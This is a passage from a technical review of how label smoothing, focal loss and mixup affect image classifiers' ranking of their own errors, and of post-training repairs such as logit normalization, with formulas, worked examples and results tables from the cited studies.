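The explanation for label smoothing's harm on memorized data therefore doesn't apply to focal loss. That explanation requires easy and hard images to share a finite target, and focal loss sets none for a one-hot label. A weaker version might still apply. At $q = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 2$, the push is more than 3,000 times weaker than under cross-entropy, so easy images almost stop moving away from hard ones. The network could lose some information about difficulty as a result, but this is speculation, and it doesn't predict how much the ranking would worsen.

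### What focal loss does at a perfect fit

*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives the example of an input that appears 100 times in the training data, 80 times with one label and 20 times with the other. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives the first class a probability of 0.8, while focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at about 0.63. At that output, the factor $w$ is 0.36 for the 80 labels that agree with the prediction and 0.85 for the 20 that disagree, so the minority labels have more influence than their 20% share.

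Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, solved the general case. Averaged over the labels an input could have, the loss is $-\sum_k P(k \mid x)(1-p_k)^{\gamma}\ln p_k$, and the outputs $p_k$ have to add up to 1. To find the minimum under this constraint, one adds the term $\mu(\sum_k p_k - 1)$, where $\mu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and sets the derivative with respect to each $p_k$ to zero. The result is

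$$P(k \mid x)\,g(p_k) = \mu, \qquad g(q) = \frac{(1-q)^{\gamma}}{q} - \gamma\,(1-q)^{\gamma-1}\ln q$$

The product is the same for every class, so the true probability of class $k$ is proportional to $1/g(p_k)$. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the true probabilities themselves:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{1/g(p_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/g(p_j)}$$

This formula is also the correction that Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose. It recovers the true probabilities from the outputs of a perfectly fitted network and needs no tuning. At $\gamma = 0$ it changes nothing, because $g(q)$ is then $1/q$.

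They also proved that $1/g$ always rises with the output. The class with the largest output is therefore the most probable one, so focal loss does not reduce accuracy when the fit is perfect. The largest output is too low whenever it exceeds 0.5, unless the network is completely certain. At 0.5 or below, it can be slightly too high if there are many classes and $\gamma$ is small.

Choosing the right class for each input does not guarantee that the inputs are ranked correctly. With two classes, the ranking is also preserved. The second output is 1 minus the first, so the true probability of the top class depends only on the MSP and rises with it. With three or more classes, that probability also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, as two inputs with $\gamma = 2$ show.

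| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's outputs | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 |
| 1/g of each output | 0.838, 0.795, 0.009 | 0.754, 0.244, 0.244 |
| Sum | 1.642 | 1.242 |
| True probabilities | 0.510, 0.484, 0.006 | 0.607, 0.196, 0.196 |

Input A has the higher MSP, but its prediction is wrong 49% of the time, compared with 39% for input B. A system that had to reject one of them based on MSP would wrongly reject B. This happens even though the network has fitted the loss exactly, whereas a perfect fit with label smoothing preserves the order.

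### Is the effect large enough?

The same formula shows where such mistakes can occur. For a given MSP, the true probability of the top class depends on how the model divides the rest among the other classes. The table gives the range of this true probability at a perfect fit when there are many classes. It includes $\gamma = 3$ because Singh et al. and Zhu et al. both used that value on CIFAR.

| MSP | True top probability, γ = 2 | True top probability, γ = 3 |
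|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 to 0.672 | 0.500 to 0.770 |
| 0.6 | 0.748 to 0.819 | 0.813 to 0.902 |
| 0.7 | 0.906 to 0.923 | 0.956 to 0.970 |
| 0.8 | 0.973 to 0.978 | 0.993 to 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 0.9968 to 0.9974 | 0.9996 to 0.9997 |

The ambiguity is large at an MSP of 0.5 but almost gone by 0.8. It therefore has little effect on errors near the top of the ranking, which count most in AURC. AUROC could still fall, but mainly because of pairs in which the correct prediction also has a low MSP.

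Temperature scaling gives a rough estimate of the total. Komisarenko and Kull split focal loss into an ordinary loss, minimized at the true probabilities, and a fixed map that raises confidence, which is again the correcting transformation. With two classes, the map differs from temperature scaling by less than 0.001 at a well-chosen temperature. With three classes, the best match for $\gamma = 2$ is a temperature of about 0.46, and the discrepancy grows with $\gamma$, reaching 8 percentage points at $\gamma = 9$.

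With a perfect fit, focal loss thus gives roughly the true probabilities softened by a temperature of about 2.2. Applying this temperature to the true probabilities of inputs A and B gives MSPs of 0.475 and 0.455, so temperature scaling also reverses their order. For $\gamma = 3$, the matching temperature is about 2.8 with three classes and 2.3 with four. Temperatures for overconfident networks usually lie between 1.5 and 3, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments such scaling lowered the baselines' AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

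A loss of that size would account for most of the harm measured for focal loss, including the 1.6 points on ImageNet, but not the 6.4 points that VGG-16 lost on CIFAR-10. The comparison is approximate because temperature scaling started from the baselines' own estimates rather than the true probabilities, and nobody has matched the two maps for 100 or 1,000 classes.

A bigger problem is that trained networks are often far from the perfect fit. Charoenphakdee and colleagues applied the correction to residual networks with 8 to 110 layers, training each setting ten times. It greatly improved the 110-layer network's ECE on SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers, but worsened it on CIFAR-10. The correction also became less effective when they used deeper networks or cut the CIFAR-10 training data to a tenth.

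They suspect that the networks overfit the one-hot labels and become overconfident, so raising their confidence further is a mistake. Komisarenko and Kull explain focal loss's good calibration by the same cancellation, in which the loss makes a network underconfident on its training data and the usual gap between training and test data offsets that underconfidence. If so, the CIFAR-10 networks in the ranking experiments were probably not near the optimum either, and we can infer little from the formula about the order of their errors.

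The correction needs no retraining, so one could easily apply it to a focal-loss network and measure the AUROC before and after. An improvement would show that the imperfect optimum had caused part of the harm. Charoenphakdee and colleagues report ECE and related measures of probability estimation, but not this comparison.

Komisarenko and Kull also didn't measure error ranking, but their results suggest where focal loss loses information. They trained a ResNet-50 five times per setting and temperature-scaled every network, which removes most general over- or underconfidence. On CIFAR-10, the average log loss was 0.16 for cross-entropy, 0.19 for $\gamma = 3$ and 0.23 for $\gamma = 7$, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.3% and 93.1%. On CIFAR-100, the log loss improved from 0.88 for cross-entropy to 0.81 for $\gamma = 3$ and 0.83 for $\gamma = 7$. This is weak evidence because log loss depends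 on both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities, but it fits the measurements of error ranking, in which focal loss did little harm on CIFAR-100.

### Mixup's labels are softer on average

When $\alpha = 1$, the larger of the two mixing weights lies anywhere between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used in the ranking experiments on CIFAR, it averages 0.90. Since the second image can come from any class, the average label for an image with the larger weight is

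$$\bar\lambda\,y_k + \frac{1-\bar\lambda}{K}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is 0.75 or 0.90 and the classes are equally common. This is exactly the label that label smoothing would use with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ or $\varepsilon = 0.10$. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) makes the same connection, describing mixup as implicit label smoothing because it pulls each label towards the average label.

Mixup at $\alpha = 0.2$ damaged the ranking less than label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in every CIFAR comparison by Singh and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, even though its labels are twice as soft on average. Some difference between the methods other than their average label must therefore affect the ranking.

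One possible explanation is that the mixing weight is partly visible in the image. A blend of 55% cat and 45% dog looks like a double exposure, and a cat label of 0.55 is appropriate for it. Label smoothing lowers the target for every image by the same rule, without any visible cue in the image. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) describes the mixing weight as a gauge for the network's confidence and attributes mixup's better calibration to confidence and accuracy falling together.

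Mixup could in principle improve the ranking, because a network trained to be less confident on blends of two classes might also be less confident on naturally ambiguous photographs. But few ambiguous photographs look like blends. A blurred cat, for example, is hard to recognize for a different reason, and training on blends may not lower the network's confidence on it.

The labels of the blends can also be misleading. Noh, Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *RankMixup* that a mixture of two labels may not describe the mixed image accurately. For instance, an equal blend of a bright cat and a dark dog might look almost entirely like a cat, but its label is still half dog. Thulasidasan and colleagues note that a blend can also resemble a real image with a different label. They expect this to happen more often when $\alpha$ is large, and think it partly explains the underconfidence they saw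 there. Such conflicts between image and label would add noise to the confidence scores, which could worsen the ranking even if the average confidence were right.

### Training on blends, testing on whole images

Of the three methods, only mixup trains a network on images unlike those it will classify later. At $\alpha = 1$, one image has a weight above 0.95 in 10% of the blends, compared with 58% at $\alpha = 0.2$.

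Mixup's softer labels need not lower confidence on unmixed images, as a simple model shows. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a given cat photograph has an average weight of 0.75 in the blends that contain it. The average of those blends lies three quarters of the way from the average training image to the photograph, and their average cat label is 0.775. At the average training image, the appropriate cat probability is 0.1. If the network's output rose in a straight line through these two points, it would reach exactly 1 at the unmixed photograph, so the softening would disappear at test time.

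Deep networks don't follow that line exactly. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup left fewer test predictions at very high confidence, so some of the softening carries over to whole images. *On Mixup Regularization* tested the mismatch by rescaling test images to compensate for the effect of blending. This raised accuracy and improved some other measures on most of the shifted datasets, but it worsened almost every measure on artificially corrupted images. The mismatch therefore affects predictions, though these tests measured accuracy, log loss and calibration rather than the ranking of errors.

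The effect on the ranking depends on whether the softening carries over evenly to all photographs. If easy photographs lost more confidence than doubtful ones, the effect would resemble what Xia and colleagues describe for label smoothing. Their gradient argument has a counterpart for mixup. Suppose a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog. Compared with a hard "cat" label, the mixed label adds 0.3 to the gradient on the cat logit and subtracts 0.3 from the gradient on the dog logit. It therefore pushes the top logit down if the network predicts cat and up if it predicts dog. If the network predicts fox, the gradient on the top logit is unchanged.

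This push is more uneven than label smoothing's, but it acts on blended images, where "dog" is partly right, and its strength depends on the mixing weight rather than on the chance of error for a real photograph. Training on blends changes the logits of unblended images only through the shared weights, and the algebra isn't enough to determine how uneven that change is. Xia and colleagues suggested that a similar analysis might be possible for mixup and left it to future work. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have attempted it.

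### Blended images or blended labels

Thulasidasan and colleagues gave each blend the hard label of the nearer original and found that most of mixup's calibration benefit depends on the soft labels. They measured only calibration, so their experiment doesn't show whether the soft labels also cause the harm to the ranking. The closest evidence on ranking comes from the *OpenMix* experiment, where changing only the labels of the blends raised the AUROC from below the baseline to above it. However, one half of each blend in that experiment came from an unrelated set of pictures.

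Blending the images also prevents memorization, because a network trained with mixup almost never trains on the same picture twice. When Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks for 1,000 passes through the CIFAR data, the baseline's training loss fell to zero early on, while the loss with mixup stayed well above zero. The explanation that label smoothing erases differences between memorized images therefore fits mixup poorly.

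Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* that mixup usually makes networks "less calibratable", meaning that they are worse calibrated than ordinary networks after both go through a post-training calibration step. If mixup only lowered all confidence by a common factor, that step would undo the change. The remaining error suggests that mixup distorts the scores less regularly, which is consistent with a worse ranking.

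A failed calibration step doesn't prove that mixup disturbs the ranking, because calibration can fail for reasons unrelated to the order of the errors. Wang and colleagues blame mixup's confidence penalty and avoid it by training on the original one-hot labels while still mixing the inputs, which again suggests that the mixed labels are the cause. A direct comparison is still missing. It would use one architecture and report AUROC for ordinary training, blended images with hard labels, whole images with softened labels, and full mixup.

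### Falling top logits and unfamiliar images

Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied a related failure, in which a network gives high confidence to images from classes it has never seen. They noticed it in torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained image models. Its second version of ResNet-50 classifies 80.9% of ImageNet images correctly, up from 76.2% for the first. But the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, with the top logit as the score, fell from 83.0 to 72.8.

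The newer training recipe differs in many ways, so Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes and added one ingredient at a time. Label smoothing and mixup caused most of the drop in AUROC. Mixup alone lowered it from 87.0 to 84.0 while raising accuracy from 86.4% to 86.9%. Erasing random patches of the images, altering their colours and geometry, training for longer and averaging the weights made little difference.

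They then measured the top logits and found that label smoothing and mixup both lowered them substantially, by a larger percentage on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a familiar image has a top logit of 10 and an unfamiliar one has 8. If both fall by 40%, to 6 and 4.8, their order is unchanged. But if the unfamiliar image's logit falls by only 20%, to 6.4, that image ranks higher. Xiong and colleagues proved more generally that a larger percentage fall for familiar images reduces the chance that they score higher than unfamiliar ones.

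They also offer a proof that the two methods make the top logit increase less at each training step. For label smoothing, this holds only when the prediction is correct. For mixup, the proof compares a blended image with an unblended one, and the same mismatch is an obstacle to a gradient explanation. The measured fall in the logits is better evidence than the proof.

The result resembles Xia and colleagues' finding that label smoothing suppresses the top logit most when the prediction is correct, and extends the pattern to mixup. But Xiong and colleagues themselves warn that a network can be poor at flagging its errors on familiar images without being poor at detecting unfamiliar ones.

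The choice of score also matters, because the top logit can fall without any change in the MSP. Thulasidasan and colleagues used the MSP and found that mixup improved the detection of unfamiliar images. For a VGG-16 trained on STL-10, mixup raised the AUROC from 80.6 to 83.3 against unseen ImageNet classes, and from 73.3 to 95.9 against random noise. Those tests covered one network and one training set, so they don't overturn the newer result, but they show that lower top logits don't necessarily mean a worse ranking by MSP. Connecting the two would require comparing the top logits of correct predictions and errors at equal MSP in a network trained with mixup, as Xia and colleagues did for label smoothing.

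Xiong and colleagues found most of the damage in the last layer. A score based on distances between features, which doesn't use the logits, separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost as well in the newer ResNet-50 (79.9) as in the older one (80.6). Retraining only the last layer with ordinary cross-entropy raised the AUROC of the top logit from 72.8 to 83.1, slightly above the older model's, but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. On the 200-class data, the same retraining raised the AUROC of a network trained with the full newer recipe from 82.8 to 85.6, still below the older recipe's 87.0. The features had therefore also deteriorated, but much less than the logits.

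## Repairing the ranking after training by normalizing the logits

A better confidence score can undo much of the damage without retraining the network or changing its predictions. It changes only the order in which a system accepts them. Logit normalization, the main repair of this kind, came out of an attempt to fix some public image classifiers that were very accurate but surprisingly bad at ranking their own errors.

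### Accurate public models with a poor ranking

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers from torchvision and timm. With the MSP as the confidence score, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which classifies about 86% of the images correctly, had the lowest AUROC. No threshold could raise its accuracy on the accepted images above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM, a less accurate vision transformer, exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half. EfficientNet-V2-XL still had the better AURC because its higher accuracy outweighed its worse ranking.

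The survey didn't find a clear cause. Distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, improved AUROC more than any other training technique. The best models were all vision transformers, but other vision transformers did much worse. Neither the amount of training data nor the use of altered images explained the difference.

Xia and colleagues later looked through public training code and found label smoothing in the recipes of many of the models that did badly, including EfficientNet-V2, ConvNeXt and Swin. They note that it is so routine on ImageNet that papers often don't mention it. Their finding fits the controlled experiments, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from label smoothing, since recipes can include other methods too, as EfficientNet-V2's does with mixup. Galil and colleagues list some of the best transformers they tested as trained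 with label smoothing, which would make them counterexamples, but Xia and colleagues could not confirm this training detail from the original papers or code.

### Why a low temperature helps

Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved the ranking, while Zhu and colleagues had found the opposite for their cross-entropy baselines. Temperature can explain the difference. In Galil and colleagues' survey, the models whose ranking improved tended to have a temperature below 1, and those with a temperature above 1 tended to rank worse after scaling. Ordinary baselines are usually overconfident and need a temperature above 1, whereas label smoothing and mixup can push the best temperature below 1.

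Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the top class's exponential shows what a low temperature does:

$$\text{MSP}(z/T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_k)/T}}$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to one of the other classes. Lowering $T$ shrinks every term, but it shrinks those of the least likely classes most. At a very low temperature, only the term for the second most likely class matters, so the score ranks predictions by the gap between the two largest logits.

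With 1,000 classes this can change the order a lot, because tiny probabilities on hundreds of unlikely classes can add up to more than the probability of the second most likely class. So Rabanser and Papernot's finding that calibration rarely changes the order has exceptions.

The best temperature for calibration can differ from the best one for ranking. The usual procedure picks the temperature that minimizes the average log loss on held-out data. Cattelan and Silva also tried the temperature that minimizes AURC. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the NAURC was 0.440 with the plain MSP, 0.351 with the calibration temperature and 0.196 with the ranking temperature.

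### From a training method to a confidence score

The idea of normalizing logits came from work on training. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, observed that multiplying all the logits by a constant above 1 never changes the prediction but lowers the loss on every example the network already gets right. Cross-entropy training therefore keeps enlarging the logits. To stop this, they divided the logits by their Euclidean norm $\lVert z \rVert_2$ inside the loss:

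$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau \lVert z \rVert_2)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/(\tau \lVert z \rVert_2)}}$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $\tau$ is a fixed temperature. Only the relative sizes of the logits affect this loss.

They aimed to detect images from classes the network had never seen, not to rank errors. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, used photographed house numbers as the unfamiliar images, and set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar ones. The share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 50.3% to 8.0%. The method left the probabilities badly calibrated, with an ECE of 67% on CIFAR-10, but temperature scaling reduced this to 0.4%.

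At test time, Wei and colleagues used the ordinary MSP of the unnormalized logits, so the size of the logits still affected the score. Cattelan and Silva do the reverse. They leave the training alone and remove the size of the logits afterwards, in five steps:

1. Subtract the average of an input's logits, $\bar z$, from each of them, so that they add up to zero.
2. Divide the results by their $p$-norm.
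3. Use the largest normalized logit as the confidence score.
4. Repeat this on held-out labelled data for several values of $p$, such as the whole numbers up to 10, and keep the value with the lowest AURC.
5. Compare that AURC with the MSP's on the same data, and go back to the MSP if normalization brings no improvement.

The first three steps amount to

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k - \bar z)}{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} |z_j - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

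The score is close to 1 when the top logit is much larger in absolute value than all the others, and falls as others approach it. A larger $p$ reduces the influence of small logits. The predicted class stays the same because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number don't change which logit is largest.

### Results on 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested more than 20 adjustable scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers. They used every ImageNet classifier in torchvision and some from timm, mainly models that the earlier survey had highlighted. They tuned each score on 5,000 images, measured the ranking on another 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits.

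The table gives the NAURC for two contrasting models and the average reduction in NAURC over all 84. The average counts any reduction below 0.01 as zero, including cases where the score made the ranking worse, on the assumption that the user would then keep the MSP.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average reduction, 84 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| MSP, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
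| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| Top logit without normalization | 0.768 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Top logit after normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalizing the logits cut the NAURC by 62% and raised the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.874. It also let the model reach a 2% error rate while answering 55.3% of the images. With the MSP, the model could not reach that error rate at any coverage.

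Normalizing the logits lowered the AUROC of VGG16, an older and less accurate network whose MSP already ranked its errors well, from 0.866 to 0.855. Such models need the fallback to the MSP.

Of the 84 models, 58 improved by more than 0.01 and the other 26 kept the MSP. The proportion would probably differ in another collection of models, since Cattelan and Silva chose some of these for their known problems.

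Differences in training are more likely to be the main cause than differences in architecture. Torchvision offers a small network called MNASNet in several sizes. With the MSP, size 1.0 had an NAURC of 0.183, and normalization didn't improve it. Size 1.3 had an NAURC of 0.327, which normalization lowered to 0.183. Architecture is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two sizes of the same design.

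After the repair, models of similar accuracy ranked their errors about equally well, with NAURCs roughly between 0.15 and 0.23. Much of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and ranking in public models therefore came from the MSP. Cattelan and Silva also report that accuracy almost completely determined the models' order by AURC after the repair, but this is weaker evidence because AURC depends on accuracy by definition.

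The table also shows that the gap between the two largest logits, which requires no normalization or tuning, achieved about four fifths of the average reduction.

### Networks that differ only in label smoothing

Xia and colleagues compared networks that differed only in smoothing strength, so they could test whether normalization repairs the harm done by label smoothing in particular, which isn't possible with the public models. Normalization greatly improved how well the smoothed networks ranked their errors, bringing them close to the cross-entropy baselines, but hardly changed the baselines. The pattern was the same for the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer on ImageNet, the segmentation network on Cityscapes and the DenseNet on CIFAR-100. In the street scene where the smoothed network had confidently labelled part of the pavement as road, normalization sharply lowered its confidence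 in that error.

These results also settle part of the question about compressed features, because label smoothing can't have erased the part of the ranking that normalization restored. A network trained with label smoothing can keep its small gain in accuracy and, once its logits are normalized, reject errors almost as well as the baseline.

### How much labelled data it needs

Normalization has one parameter to tune and few values to try, so it needs little labelled data. When Cattelan and Silva cut the tuning set from 5,000 images to 500, or one image for every two classes, the average reduction in NAURC from normalization fell from 0.069 to 0.067, while the reduction from a tuned temperature fell from 0.058 to 0.052. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 100 images were enough to get close to the best result.

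Fixing $p$ at 5 for every model gave an average reduction of 0.068, almost as large as tuning it gave. Using $p=2$, the Euclidean norm from the training method, gave only 0.015, probably because the squares of hundreds of small logits still add up to a large number. Someone without labelled data could therefore set $p$ to 5, but would not know whether their model should keep the MSP instead. The averages omit this risk because they count every harmful case as a reduction of zero.

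### Corrupted and newly collected images

The repair also has to work on images that differ from the tuning data. Cattelan and Silva chose $p$ on ImageNet, then tested the score on ImageNet-v2 and on ImageNet-C, which contains the original images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Normalization helped the models about as much on ImageNet-v2 as on the original test images.

A ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate on clean images and 58.9% accurate at the second level of corruption. To be 80.8% accurate again on the images it answered, it could answer 52.3% of the corrupted images with the MSP, 55.9% with a tuned temperature and 58.6% with normalization. On ImageNet-v2, the share it could answer at the same accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.7%.

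These gains are modest, and neither test set contains anything as unfamiliar as the sketches that smoothed networks often misclassified with high confidence. Xia and colleagues report the results of normalization on their ordinary test images but not on the mixture of photographs and sketches, where a repair would matter more.

### Too much probability on unlikely classes

Cattelan and Silva found that normalization helped less confident models most, while models that often gave an MSP above 0.999 tended to gain little. This contradicted their initial expectation that normalization would work by reducing overconfidence. They had reasoned that if unusually large logits marked inputs on which the network had overfitted, dividing by the size of the logits would lower the confidence of likely errors. They suspect that label smoothing and mixup cause the underconfidence in the models that gained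 most.

The revised explanation is that some networks give too much probability to classes that are practically ruled out. Label smoothing directly trains networks to do this, since its targets give every wrong class a small probability. If the probability a trained network gives these classes varies from image to image for reasons unrelated to the chance of error, the variation adds noise to the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

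This effect was measured in EfficientNet-B3 by comparing how much different classes contributed to the confidence score. In the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classes ranked 100th or lower together contributed about twice as much as the second-ranked class. With a temperature tuned for ranking, they contributed only 0.005 times as much, and with logit normalization, 0.024 times as much.

Normalization resembles temperature scaling because a temperature-scaled MSP also contains a $p$-norm, with $p = 1/T$:

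$$\text{MSP}(z/T) = \left(\frac{e^{z_{\text{top}}}}{\left(\sum_{j}(e^{z_j})^{p}\right)^{1/p}}\right)^{p}$$

The outer power doesn't change the order, so temperature scaling ranks inputs by the largest exponential divided by the $p$-norm of all the exponentials. Normalization instead divides the largest centred logit by the $p$-norm of all the centred logits. After centring, the logits of most unlikely classes are near zero, so their $p$-th powers almost vanish. Temperature scaling needs a very low temperature to make the contribution of these classes negligible, and this can also suppress moderately likely classes that still carry information.

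### High top logits on errors

Xia and colleagues object that this explanation doesn't account for how correct predictions differ from errors. They are right, for the same reason that lower confidence alone couldn't explain the damage.

Their own explanation is that errors in smoothed networks have higher top logits than correct predictions with the same MSP, a difference they attribute to the suppression gradient. If normalization assigns less confidence to predictions with high top logits, it moves these errors down the ranking. The cross-entropy networks show no such difference for normalization to correct.

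To show that normalization penalizes high top logits, they add the same positive constant to every logit. The softmax probabilities don't change. But if all the logits are positive, the top logit divided by the $p$-norm gets smaller, because the constant brings the other logits proportionally closer to the top one. For the cat picture's logits of 4, 2 and 1, the ratio with $p=4$ is 0.984. Adding 10 to each gives 14, 12 and 11, and the ratio falls to 0.849.

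The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to the method that both papers use, because centring removes any constant added to all the logits. After centring, both sets of logits in the example become 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, and both score 0.917. Xia and colleagues note that centring made little difference in their experiments, because the average logit was already about 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across images. The argument still fails, because uniform shifts can't distinguish errors from correct predictions if the average logit is almost the same for every image.

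### Where the extra information lies

An input's centred logits equal the logarithms of its softmax probabilities minus the mean of those logarithms, so computing the normalized score requires only the probabilities. Any information the score uses beyond the MSP must therefore come from how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

Two predictions with ten classes and the same MSP illustrate this.

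| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Centred logits | 3.6 and nine at −0.4 | 4.5, 2.44 and eight at −0.8675 |
| Probabilities | 0.8585 and nine at 0.016 | 0.8585, 0.109 and eight at 0.004 |
| MSP | 0.8585 | 0.8585 |
| Normalized score, p = 4 | 0.9997 | 0.977 |
| MSP with T = 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 4.00 | 2.06 |

Prediction A spreads the remaining probability evenly, and prediction B gives most of it to one other class. In the normalized score, each of the nine small logits in prediction A contributes only $0.4^4 \approx 0.026$, compared with 168 for the top logit. The second-largest logit in prediction B contributes 35, compared with 410 for the top logit, which lowers B's score. Scoring with a low temperature or with the logit gap also ranks A above B.

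By Cattelan and Silva's explanation, A deserves more confidence because the probability it gives to nine unlikely classes means little, while by Xia and colleagues' explanation, B deserves less because its top logit is higher. The two explanations describe much the same pattern, since at the same MSP a single strong competing class goes with a higher top logit. The first explains how the score separates A from B, and the second gives evidence that errors in smoothed networks look more like B.

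Xia and colleagues give a second argument that, unlike the first, holds after centring. In it, they add the constant only to the largest logits. Adding 1 to the two largest logits of prediction B raises its MSP from 0.859 to 0.876 but lowers its normalized score from 0.977 to 0.965. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and found that, among test images with similar MSPs, the normalized score generally fell as the top logit rose. Their description of what normalization does is therefore right for these networks, even though the uniform-shift proof doesn't establish it.

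Normalization can probably help even without label smoothing. Cattelan and Silva trained a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, random cropping and flipping, and normalization again gave a better ranking than the other scores they compared. Xia and colleagues saw no notable benefit for their cross-entropy DenseNet on the same dataset. Both results are shown as curves without numerical values, so it is hard to judge how much they disagree. They suggest that normalization is worth testing on any classifier, whether or not it was trained with soft labels.

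### Where normalization fails

With two classes, normalization cannot rank errors. The two centred logits are equal in size and opposite in sign, so every input gets the same score, $2^{-1/p}$. Temperature scaling and the logit gap rank two-class inputs in the same order as the MSP, so none of these scores can repair the rankings that label smoothing damaged on the bank, online-shop and film-review data.

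Normalization also discards the overall size of the logits, which can be informative. If all the logits of prediction A were a tenth as large, its MSP would be 0.14, barely above the 0.1 of a random guess among ten classes, but its normalized score would still be 0.9997. A cross-entropy network can have larger logits on easy images than on hard ones, and normalization removes that difference, which may be why VGG16 got worse.

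Another weakness is that the norm uses absolute values, so a strongly negative logit lowers the score just as a high logit for a rival class does, even though the network gives that class almost no probability. A prediction with one logit at 4.09, eight at 0.21 and one at −5.79 has about the same MSP as predictions A and B, but its normalized score is only 0.67. The gap between its top logit and the next highest is almost as large as in prediction A, so there is no good reason to trust it so much less. The good results on ImageNet suggest that such cases do little harm there, but they could matter more with few classes.

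Normalization also leaves some errors ranked as confident. In one Cityscapes scene, Xia and colleagues found a large misclassified area that the smoothed network labelled with high confidence. Normalization lowered its confidence in some errors along the edges of objects but didn't fix the whole area. The cross-entropy network was also confident about much of this area, so a repair that only removes the effect of label smoothing can't be expected to catch those errors. They lay mainly where the texture of a median strip changed, and even the correct label may be uncertain there.

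The normalized score is not a probability. Cattelan and Silva normalized the logits and then applied a softmax, tuning both the temperature and $p$ for AURC. The resulting probabilities had an average ECE of 10.8%, compared with 13.1% for the plain MSP and 3.0% for ordinary temperature scaling. A system that needs both a good ranking and calibrated probabilities can use the normalized score to decide which inputs to reject and temperature scaling to report probabilities.

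### Newer scores and related methods

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) takes a more general approach to choosing a score, treating rejection as a statistical test of whether a prediction is right or wrong. The best score for such a test is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed evidence would be if the prediction were right with how probable it would be if the prediction were wrong. The MSP is optimal for this test under certain assumptions, which poorly calibrated networks can violate. The paper leaves aside the effects of calibration, so its theory doesn't directly address the damage from label smoothing.

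*SmoothOperator* (2026) describes PostMax, a score for detecting unknown classes. It divides the top logit by the norm of the features instead of the norm of the logits, then converts the result into a probability with an increasing function, which doesn't affect the order. The size of the features can contain information that the softmax probabilities lack, so a score like this might help where logit normalization can't. But scores designed to detect unknown classes don't necessarily rank errors well. Xia and colleagues found that one of them, the energy score, which is computed from all the logits, did much worse than the MSP at rejecting errors.

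*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that a modified version of logit normalization during training improved several scores for detecting unfamiliar images. This is not evidence about ranking errors on familiar ones. Normalizing during training can also reduce accuracy. With the default settings, Zhou and colleagues measured 74.3% accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 76.9% for label smoothing. Better settings might narrow that gap. Normalizing the logits after training leaves accuracy unchanged because it doesn't change the predicted class.

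## Repairing a trained model or training it differently

Cattelan and Silva, like Xia and colleagues, change only the confidence score, so the trained network and its accuracy stay the same. Zhu and colleagues change the training so that the MSP itself ranks errors well. Changing the score is usually the only option for someone who downloads a finished model, but someone who trains their own can do either. The choice then depends on how much of the ranking a new score can recover and whether better training can improve on ordinary cross-entropy.

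### What a repair has to change

A repair must reduce the ranking error, which Rabanser and Papernot define as follows. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the network's prediction for input $x$ is right. At coverage $c$ the system accepts a set of inputs $A_c$, while the best set of the same size, $A_c^*$, contains the inputs with the highest $a(x)$. The ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong set:

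$$\text{ranking error}(c) = \mathbb{E}[a(x) \mid x \in A_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[a(x) \mid x \in A_c]$$

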